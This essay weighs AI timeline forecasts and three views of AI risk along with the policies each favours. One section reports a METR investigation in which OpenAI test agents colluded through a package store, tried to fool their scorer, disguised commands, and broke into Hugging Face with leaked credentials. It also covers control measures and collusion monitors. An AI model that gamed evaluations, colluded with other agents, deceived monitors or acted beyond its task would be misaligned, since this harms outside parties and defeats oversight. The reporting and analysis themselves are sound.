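The AI Futures Project made one of the largest changes. In its 10 November update, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will likely arrive in 2027. They give Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. "Likely" is a weak claim here, since even Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, said in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) that full automation of AI research was only "slightly more likely than not" in 2027.

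Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gives similar odds. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development doesn't slow. He also put the risk of AI taking over or disempowering humanity in that year closer to 10% than to 1%. Other experts are far less worried, giving an AI-related catastrophe a 0.3% chance by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

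Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagrees with Kokotajlo mainly about whether AI could keep improving itself on a roughly fixed stock of chips and data. Erdil gives such runaway improvement a 10% to 20% chance in the next three years, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He still expects that by next year AI will be able to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed and beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop.

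Dwarkesh Patel has long criticized how poorly AI learns on the job, but he repeats in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) that he expects superintelligence by 2030. Croxton reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the probability of SAR in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under".

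| Forecaster | When | What they forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | SAR | Under 50% in 2027 |
| Christiano | November 2026 | AI much better than people at almost everything | About 1 in 3 within a year |
| Sentinel | November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
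| Patel | November 2026 | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Metaculus and Manifold, combined | December 2025 | AGI | 50% by 2030 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | AGI, under two definitions | Median of 2047 or 2116 |

The last two rows come from the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model post. Manifold is a forecasting site like Metaculus, and the two sites' combined estimate is now a year old.

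The survey's two dates are a reason to be cautious about expert opinion. The researchers estimated that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but would not be able to do every occupation until 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the second milestone should come no later than the first. Answers also changed a lot depending on whether respondents gave the probability of a milestone by a given year or the year in which it would reach a given probability. The AI Futures Project suspects that most of these experts had not thought much about when AGI would arrive.

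### How the AI Futures Project gets to 2027

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to date SAR:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
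| Extend how much each point on the capabilities index adds to research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, which assumes that software improvements alone can sustain the feedback loop | Sometime in 2027 |
| Run the AI Futures Model and keep only the runs that match METR's findings for November | February 2027 |

Research taste is skill at choosing which experiments to run and learning from them. The straight-line method gives 2027 even if progress doesn't accelerate further, because recent progress has been so fast. The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them use METR's report on Anthropic or Anthropic's own figures. If Anthropic's progress has sped up less than METR thinks, several of the dates would be later.

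The February date has another problem. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's report that AI is progressing 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, a speedup that large by November was very unlikely under their own model, with a chance of less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive. They looked for the cause of the mismatch in the model's parameters and structure, but their analysis was preliminary and they reached no strong conclusions.

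When a model assigns an observation such a low probability, either the model or the observation may be wrong. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's true speedup were only 1.3. If AI caused 80% of that, AI's contribution would be a speedup of about 1.2, far less than the 1.7 that contradicted the model.

The last method in the table instead accepts the 1.7 speedup and keeps the model. It discards the great majority of simulated histories and forecasts from the unusual ones that remain. By September 2026 in the median remaining history, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher. That is hard to reconcile with how badly models did at designing AI evaluations in METR's November test. Lifland and colleagues also tried requiring a speedup of 1.2 in May, which made growth slower and SAR later.

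Some of the group's earlier changes came from judgment as much as from data. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI so good that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives as one reason that Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one. The change removes about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months at his estimated pace, but no measurement shows which horizon is right.

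By August, the group preferred a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of one means no help, so Lifland and colleagues estimated how long the excess over one takes to double. Suppose an Automated Coder needs an uplift of 17, and the excess doubles every six months. From an uplift of 2, the excess has to double four times, from 1 to 16, which takes two years. From an uplift of 5, it has to double only twice, which takes one year. If an exaggerated survey answer puts uplift at 5 when it is really 2, the forecast date will be a year too early.

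### Eighteen months of low guesses

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

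Todd included his own forecasts, some from an article he published in March 2025 and others for a forecasting panel he joined that August. The table shows some of the forecasts he compared with results:

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
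| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks that people do with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

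The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences estimated when AI would solve an unsolved maths problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026, about 28 years before the median forecast. Todd had given such a result only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who expected it, and Gary Marcus had called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

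Todd traces his errors to two causes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he often forecast a pace halfway between the old and new trends, but the faster trend continued. He also misread how test scores rise. When a score is low, steady progress tends to multiply it by a constant, so the same progress that raises a score from 2% to 4% would raise it from 10% to 20%. A forecast of 12%, which assumes the score gains two points each time, would be far too low.

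Todd made only five formal forecasts for the panel, which is a small sample. Three of the results fell or seem likely to fall within his stated ranges, and in the other two cases progress was faster than he predicted. The forecasts also aren't independent tests. If AI reasoning improves faster than expected, scores in mathematics and programming both rise, so one surprise can make several forecasts wrong. In a period when progress sped up, the most bullish forecasters will look best even if they were bullish for bad reasons, and they could look worst over the next 18 months.

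Forecasters also made smaller errors on questions that weren't about benchmarks. Most correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives company leaders and other famous forecasters much lower marks. It had settled five predictions by September, and only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The misses included Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021. The site chooses the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are probably less accurate than average. It also counts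 a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, whereas Todd would call it only a little too optimistic. A forecast that is a year too early is much more useful to anyone deciding whether to prepare than one that is 28 years too late.

### How well did *AI 2027* do?

*AI 2027* is a useful test because it made many specific predictions about one fast scenario. The team behind it didn't present the scenario as their best guess. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reported at publication that Kokotajlo considered 2027 the most likely year for an intelligence explosion, but his median was 2028. Other team members had later medians and suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

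In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. That estimate doesn't account for slower growth in computing power and staff or for AI's help with research.

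The figure depends on how one combines the predictions. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while averaging individual predictions gave 75%, and their median was 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the lower figures, which makes their grading of their own work more credible.

In July, the world was behind the scenario on most measurable quantities, but if METR's estimate is right, AI's acceleration of research is five months ahead of it. AI may have become useful to researchers earlier than its other results would suggest, or METR's estimate may be too high.

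### Sixty years of early dates

Older forecasts tended to be too optimistic, which supports the sceptics. In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997. In 1965, Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, and I. J. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not appear in the 20th century.

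These failures are a reason to be cautious about any predicted date, but they don't mean the next one is wrong. If superintelligence is possible, people will probably predict it too early many times before someone gets the date right. It matters more whether current methods share the flaws of the old ones. Simon had no trend to extend, but today's forecasters have several years of measurements.

A forecast based on a measured trend can still repeat an earlier mistake. *Making AI Inevitable*, a paper on the problems of predicting technological change, argues that later forecasts inherit assumptions from earlier ones. Forecasts by Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson, based on how much computing power advanced AI would need, are an example of the risk. Scott Alexander says in a retrospective, quoted in a reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, that they were close on spending and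 the price of computing power, and so roughly predicted today's data centres. But they assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and he puts the true figure at about 200%. Cotra's number came mainly from one paper. Over five years, 30% growth multiplies efficiency by 3.7 and 200% growth multiplies it by 243, so the forecast would have been too low by a factor of 65.

In that case, the inherited assumption made AI look further away than it was. Many forecasters now use METR's time horizon, and if it overstates what AI can do in real work, it makes all their predicted dates too early.

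### Are the forecasters independent?

Several well-informed people now expect superintelligence soon, but they mostly did not reach that view independently, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. METR published its report on Anthropic on 5 November. In an update five days later, the AI Futures Project named the report as the biggest single influence, and Mowshowitz describes both that update and Christiano's new predictions as reactions to the report. On 17 November, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Timelines are getting crazy short* that Christiano's interview, published the day before, had given him another reason to shorten his own timelines.

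Forecasters sensibly learn from well-informed colleagues, so counting forecasters overstates the evidence. If six forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.7 with one another, the six provide about as much information as 1.3 independent forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a dashboard on which leading AI models forecast catastrophic risks, and says the best models approach superforecasters in accuracy. But AI models might not add much independent evidence, because models that have read much the same material may make the same mistakes.

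Erdil's view is therefore especially informative. He has heard the same arguments and still gives an intelligence explosion at most a 20% chance within three years. But he and Kokotajlo agree that even this probability is high enough to require a serious plan.

### Do forecasters react more to alarming news?

Tadepalli calls people's reactions to METR's report "suspiciously asymmetric". Some people wrote that the results made them feel physically ill. If forecasters shorten their timelines after alarming evidence but ignore reassuring evidence, their predicted dates will move earlier whatever the truth is.

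Under probability theory, a forecaster's current probability should equal the average of the probabilities they would hold after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence by 2030 a 40% chance and thinks METR is equally likely to find an acceleration or not. If finding one would raise their probability to 60%, finding none should lower it to 20%. If they would stay at 40% after finding none, they should have started at 50%. People rarely write down in advance how they would react to each result, so it's hard to tell whether they follow this rule.

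The charge is weak against the AI Futures Project, which has moved its dates in both directions. Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion went from 2027 to 2028 before *AI 2027* came out, and by the end of 2025 he didn't expect even an Automated Coder until late 2029. A fair check on other people would be whether they lengthened their timelines after OpenAI's survey of its researchers and Google DeepMind's return to the frontier, which Tadepalli considers evidence of a smaller speedup.

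Mowshowitz explains the sudden shift differently. He thinks many people are updating late, since OpenAI and Anthropic had already described how fast they were moving. Todd's results support this, because if nearly everyone has been guessing too low, most corrections should go in the same direction. But Mowshowitz also worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default when it is only a possibility. Forecasters who underestimated test scores should raise their forecasts of test scores, but they need a further argument to extend that correction to TED-AI.

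### From benchmarks to superintelligence

Accurate benchmark forecasts show that a forecaster understands the trends and takes them seriously. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) attributes the best AI forecasters' reputations partly to their believing graphs whose implications sounded like science fiction. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario was mostly wrong about politics and culture, but it correctly had chatbots developing into models that write notes to themselves and then into agents. It also came close on the size of the largest training runs.

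Superintelligence is harder to forecast than a benchmark score or a training run, because nobody knows what score it corresponds to and there are no earlier cases to learn from. The track record therefore supports the dates for SAR more than those for TED-AI, since AI research consists largely of the kind of work that benchmarks measure. Even SAR would be hard to confirm, because its definition depends on which of two things a company would rather give up, and a company is unlikely to test this by dismissing all its researchers.

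Forecasters could make this easier to check by splitting the prediction into steps. In a pilot study, METR (2025) asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters to suppose that AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. They estimated the chance that progress would then become more than three times as fast, with each year bringing as much improvement as the three years up to GPT-5. They also answered a separate question about how such an acceleration would affect society. If AI reaches the first milestone but progress doesn't speed up, it will be clear that the second step was wrong.

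The timing may also depend on politics. Nardo argues that governments, economies and culture will increasingly determine how AI develops, and that forecasters have a worse record on all three. The AI Futures Project and Christiano both assume in their forecasts that nobody slows development substantially. If companies or governments do slow it in 2027, a missed date will not show whether the forecasters understood the technology.

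## How does each view change which risks and measures come first?

People who expect superintelligence soon worry most about losing control of AI that does AI research. Those who expect general ability to come from many agents worry about what the agents will do together. Supporters of the normal-technology view are more concerned with how people use AI and who controls it.

| | Near-term view | Multi-agent view | Normal-technology view |
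|---|---|---|---|
| Main danger | People lose control of AI that automates AI research | Agents collude, or a failure spreads from one to the next, and nobody is clearly responsible | Misuse, accidents and concentrated power |
| What to test | The most capable models, including unreleased ones | Networks of agents | AI in the places where people use it |
| Warning signs | AI makes AI progress speed up; models hide what they do | Groups suddenly solve harder problems, gather resources or form tight clusters | Losses from attacks and accidents rise; a few companies control essential services |
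| First measures | A pause or slower pace, protection of model weights, an international agreement | Sandboxes, audits, reputation systems and institutions that check one another | Better defences and faster recovery |

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, the agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating, and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

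OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark, each in its own sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. Each agent had to break into a program and bring back a piece of data as proof. Some tasks were accidentally impossible. Agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents used this message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files in five days.

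Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the expected answer to any task. They didn't use it because they believed the automatic scorer would check the record of their work and reject any answer obtained by cheating. As far as METR knows, the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

Instead, the agents organised research into fooling the scorer. One agent became a coordinator and issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents recruited others for experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' scores but give the group useful information.

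The attack grew out of this research. An agent found working login details for Hugging Face online, and the group hoped that records on Hugging Face would reveal how the scorer worked. About 700 agents took part. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they thought it would help the group and were generally inclined to help their peers. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board quickly joined.

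Agents also disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the records that METR examined, though only in small tests. These counts are uncertain because METR had to analyse the records with AI agents that were often unreliable. It did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have been willing to do something worse.

### Losing control of automated research

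For people with the near-term view, the most worrying thing about the attack is that it started inside an AI company. Companies use similar agents to build and test new models. An agent with unintended goals could influence its successor's training and tamper with the evidence developers use to judge whether the successor is safe. The Hugging Face agents tried to deceive an automatic scorer rather than people, but AI companies increasingly depend on automatic scoring.

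The agents were also clumsy. They spent days on a problem that didn't exist, and SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* quotes METR's finding that they had "significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers". People with the near-term view expect better models to be less clumsy. Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the incident was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get". A more capable group might hide its work well enough that nobody would notice.

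Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents improve. Lifland and colleagues therefore want an industry-wide pause, or at least a much slower pace, followed by an international agreement. They think companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), that is, to get it to pursue the goals its developers intend.

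A pause would also make it more important to protect a model's weights, or parameters. If a company paused to make its best model safer and a rival stole that model, the rival could carry on without the safety work. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a SAR built in the near future, and perhaps the weights too.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

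Anthropic has turned part of the near-term view into a rule. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains thresholds for several dangers, including biological weapons and AI that sabotages important work. Its threshold for automated AI research has two alternative conditions:

- Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five.
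- AI progress has doubled in pace, or Anthropic expects it to. It must be plausible that automated research is a substantial cause, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

Doubling the pace of progress means making two years' usual progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power normally triples each year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the pace, it would grow 81-fold in a year. If computing power still only tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient that year, an improvement that used to take three years.

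This rule makes sense if advances in AI research speed up further advances, because a doubling would then be an early sign of much faster progress. It is less useful on the other two views. If harm depends mainly on how people use AI, faster progress inside a company is a poor measure of danger. If danger comes from groups of agents, it can grow while the models stay the same. The Hugging Face attack showed what existing models could do when they worked together, and it would not have counted towards this threshold.

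The rule is also hard to apply. In July, Anthropic revised it to exclude cases where AI only keeps progress steady by offsetting a slowdown elsewhere, and said the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

It isn't clear whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. In its public report in August, Anthropic put the speedup below two, but Brinsa reports that in the private version it called a higher overall factor "plausible". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in its stock-market filing in November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has.

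METR's best estimate of the speedup is about two, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3, so the public evidence can't show whether Anthropic's speedup is above or below two. The requirement that progress seem likely to accelerate further is even harder to check, since one speedup doesn't show that another will follow.

Crossing the threshold would not automatically stop development. Anthropic would have to get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report on the models concerned. It also plans to keep logs of all its critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It promises to delay development in only two situations:

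- Anthropic clearly has the lead and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- All its competitors with similarly capable models have strong safety measures, and Anthropic's are weaker.

Neither promise applies if several companies are equally advanced and one of them is careless, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too. This gap matters because companies are under the most pressure to cut corners when the race is close.

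Anthropic's earlier policy was stricter. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes it as a binary trigger that required the company to stop training once AI reached a certain level, unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. Anthropic dropped this pledge in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. This argument suits a company that wants to continue, but any careful company in a close race would face the same problem.

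### Calls to slow down together

A joint slowdown would avoid that problem, and support for one grew during 2026. In June, Anthropic argued that it should be possible to slow or temporarily halt work on the most advanced AI, as Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "pace" automated AI development. The AI Futures Project went further that month by proposing to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down.

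A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai treats Anthropic's proposal as part of a strategy to strengthen the company's market position. It also notes that a meaningful pause would need leading laboratories in different countries, including the United States and China, to act under the same conditions. Anthropic could be sincere and still benefit commercially, and a pause would need China's cooperation whatever Anthropic's motives.

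Each country would also want to check that the others were keeping to the agreement. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, recommends that the government and industry develop verification technology now, test it on real hardware and build a fully verifiable data centre. Without such technology, a government might have to choose between trusting a rival and letting inspectors see its most valuable secrets.

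IFP's version of pacing is milder than a pause. Experts would decide in advance which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and at what level. Companies that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move people and computing power from that research into safety work, society's defences or useful products. AI could still improve much faster than it does today, but IFP wants to avoid daily jumps in ability as large as the one with Claude Mythos.

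This is easier to defend than an immediate pause because it takes effect only if the danger appears. But it needs measurable thresholds, and Anthropic's experience shows how hard these are to write.

### Governing a network of agents

A pause on new models would do little about agents that people already use, and those agents might still become more capable as a group. At OpenAI, agents on the message board reached several milestones that METR thinks a single agent of similar ability would probably have missed, even if it ran for a very long time. Testing each agent alone would not have shown what the group could do.

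Tomašev and colleagues would therefore regulate how agents deal with one another. They propose "sandbox economies", online markets with controlled connections to the outside world. Suppose a shop's agent wants to hire another company's agent to analyse its sales. The transaction could work like this:

1. The analyst's owner registers it under an identity that nobody can forge. The identity names the person or company behind the agent, and any agents it creates are also linked to that owner.
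2. The analyst registers its role, which determines what data and tools it can use. It can read the sales figures but can't make payments.
3. For a job where mistakes would be costly, the analyst puts down a deposit.
4. It gets outside information only through approved channels. A person confirms any action with serious effects outside the market.
5. The system records each action in a log that nobody can change later.
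6. An independent AI judge compares the result with the contract. If the work is acceptable, the shop pays. If another AI overseer finds that the analyst was malicious or negligent, the deposit goes to the shop or an insurance fund.
7. The outcome affects the analyst's reputation and therefore which jobs it can get.

The deposit has to be large enough to make cheating unprofitable. Suppose an agent can gain $1,000 by cheating and the overseer catches one cheat in five. If the agent loses both its gain and its deposit when caught, cheating loses money on average once the deposit exceeds $4,000.

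That calculation assumes that each agent, or its owner, cares about its own losses. This may not be safe to rely on, because some agents in the Hugging Face attack gave up their own chance of success to help the group. Deposits may work better on the companies that own agents than on the agents.

Some OpenAI agents made it look as if they were running one command while they ran another. Even a log that nobody can alter would preserve the false command, so the log has to record what the computer actually did, using equipment the agents can't reach.

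Tomašev and colleagues would also use circuit breakers, like those that halt trading when a stock market crashes. These matter most for cascading failures. If one agent publishes a false price and thousands of others trade on it, the damage can spread before anyone reads a warning. An automatic system could first slow the agents involved, then pause all non-essential activity if that failed. Agents may learn to stay just below a fixed limit, so some triggers would be kept secret, much as financial auditors don't reveal which accounts they will check.

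Market rules such as circuit breakers work only on agents that stay in the market. A circuit breaker might have stopped the OpenAI agents' message board, which averaged about ten posts a minute for five days. But someone would have had to attach it to the package store, which nobody had intended as a place for agents to talk.

Collusion is harder to detect when agents can collude without communicating. Pricing programs, for example, can learn to keep prices high just by tracking one another's prices. Monitors could look for supposedly independent agents whose behavior is correlated, or for agents that pass money around in circles. They could also look for a cluster of agents whose abilities and resources are growing unusually fast, which might be an early sign of patchwork AGI.

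If a group of agents causes harm, it may be impossible to say which one was responsible. Tomašev and colleagues suggest borrowing from company law, which can hold a firm liable without identifying the employee at fault. Insurers could then charge more for riskier agents, which would give owners a reason to make them safer.

No single safeguard has to be perfect if the safeguards fail for different reasons. Four independent safeguards that each miss 20% of attacks would together miss only 0.16%. If all four miss the same attacks, they would together still miss 20%. This is a serious concern for safeguards that use AI, because the same trick may defeat both a judge and an overseer built on the same model.

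Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of these measures are still undeveloped. Safety checks take time and money, so careful agents could lose business to careless ones unless customers pay extra for certified safety. Whoever runs the central registry would also have a lot of power, and a company or a group of agents might take it over.

Evans and colleagues look to institutions for protection against such concentrated power. A court works because people know what a judge, a lawyer and a jury must do, whoever fills those roles. Evans and colleagues want similar roles for AI agents, with some systems checking others. For example, a labour department's AI could audit a company's hiring program for discrimination, and a court's AI could review risk assessments made by the government's AI. This would help regulators keep up with the systems they oversee, but here too the auditor and the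 audited system should not share flaws.

### Making society more resilient

Supporters of the normal-technology view would start with safeguards outside the model. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that when a model is asked to write a persuasive email, the request often doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or fraud. Email filters can look for suspicious senders and banks can look for suspicious payments, so they are better placed to stop the fraud. Testing should likewise cover the whole setting where people use AI. A medical model may pass every laboratory test and still cause accidents because tired doctors stop checking its advice.

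Narayanan and Kapoor's main policy goal is resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from it. Resilience doesn't require predicting which attack will come. For example, a hospital that can restore its records in a day loses less than one that needs a month, whether the attacker is a criminal or an escaped AI agent.

On this view, the Hugging Face attack resulted largely from ordinary security failures. Working login details were available online, the package store did not keep its users apart, and OpenAI gave agents impossible tasks. Many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and Hugging Face cut off the remaining access the next day. Better security at either company might have prevented the attack without a pause or a new kind of market.

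This is a better explanation of how the agents got in than of why hundreds of them tried. OpenAI has said that its agents were using unauthorised message boards in training as early as May, two months before the attack, which also raises the question of how quickly companies learn from accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss, but the agents knowingly acted against the limits of their task.

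The normal-technology view also conflicts with some near-term measures. Limiting advanced AI to a few approved companies would make it easier to monitor, but it would also concentrate power and leave many organisations dependent on the same few models. Narayanan and Kapoor think this would make society more fragile. IFP sees a related danger in automated research. If a company kept its best models for its own use, the gap between its abilities and everyone else's could grow, giving it unusual economic power or an advantage in cyberattacks.

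### Does fear of a single mind misdirect policy?

Evans and colleagues argue that the idea of one superior mind leads to "policies aimed at preventing a technology that may never exist". They would put as much effort into institutions for agents as into building agents.

The multi-agent objection is a good one when applied to testing, because a company that tests one model at a time could certify it as safe and then run ten thousand copies that behave differently together. The objection is weaker against calls to slow automated research, which don't depend on the AI being a single mind. A SAR could be a large group of agents, and people could still lose control of it. Tomašev and colleagues include emergency controls against "runaway intelligence" in their own proposal, so people can hold the multi-agent view and still worry about an intelligence explosion.

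Evans and colleagues are also more confident than the evidence allows. If they are wrong, waiting for proof could be dangerous. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* warns that automated research could speed up AI progress "with little warning", while much of the best information remains inside companies. Suppose the technology to verify an international agreement takes two years to build. If a government starts building it only after proof of a runaway process, the AI Futures Project's forecasts suggest that the process might not stay manageable for those two years.

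That is a strong reason to prepare early but a weaker reason to pause early, because verification technology can sit unused if the danger never appears, while a pause has drawbacks from the day it starts.

### The cost of acting on the wrong view

The table gives rough judgments, since nobody has measured these costs.

| Policy | If the near-term view is right | If the multi-agent view is right | If the normal-technology view is right |
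|---|---|---|---|
| Pause and tight control of models | Best fit | Groups of existing agents remain dangerous | Delayed benefits and more power for a few companies |
| Rules for networks of agents | Companies may lose control of research systems outside the regulated market | Best fit | Extra costs and slower adoption of mostly harmless agents |
| Resilience alone | Defences may come too late | Each organisation protects itself but may miss failures that spread between them | Best fit |

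The worst outcomes are in the bottom left of the table, because a lost year of progress is easier to recover from than permanent loss of control. Suppose a one-year joint pause costs 1% of a year's world output, and a catastrophe would cost as much as 100 years of output. The pause would then be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than one in 10,000, so someone who thinks the near-term view is probably wrong could still support a pause.

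But similar arithmetic can justify almost any precaution against a large enough disaster. The argument also holds only if a pause lowers the risk. A pause by only the most careful companies could raise it, for the reason Anthropic gives. A badly designed pause could also delay medicines or leave less money for safety research. The case for a pause depends heavily on whether the main competitors would join and whether anyone could verify that they had stopped.

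### Measures that fit all three views

Several measures would be useful whichever of the three views is right, and they also meet most of IFP's criteria for policy. IFP looks for policies that target serious and irreversible harm, do little to slow the spread of existing AI, and have benefits even if automated research never becomes dangerous. It also wants to avoid policies that put careful companies and countries at a disadvantage or create powers that a government is likely to misuse.

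Limiting what agents can do is the clearest example. An agent that doesn't need internet access or permission to spend money shouldn't have it. Luuk argues that such limits help at any level of intelligence. In one of his simulations of a purely digital field, a highly intelligent agent made discoveries 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one. When ten of the steps required slow outside approval, it was only 2.8 times as fast, because its intelligence didn't shorten the wait. The result depends on the agent being unable to get round the approval, and the OpenAI agents were good at getting round such controls. Luuk accepts that purely digital fields are harder to protect, and suggests adding physical steps.

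Companies should also report serious incidents and let outsiders investigate them. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, with access to the models and their training data. These investigations could reveal whether an incident came from a model's goals, interactions between agents or poor security, which the three groups disagree about.

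Better information about automated research would help for a similar reason. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used AI models to break down arguments about AI from the Lex Fridman podcast. Optimists and pessimists about existential risk disagreed mainly about forecasts and about cause and effect, and rarely about current facts. For example, Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. Podcast guests are not a representative sample, but evidence can narrow disagreements like these. Figures on how much AI speeds up research, and on how much of the speedup comes from extra computing power, would be a good start.

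Stronger defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases also fit all three views, since they would help against criminals, hostile governments and AI agents alike.

Protecting model weights from theft also has wide support, but people disagree about keeping models closed. People with the near-term view may want to ban the public release of weights for the most capable models, because nobody can recall them afterwards. People who worry more about concentrated power may want companies to release those weights.
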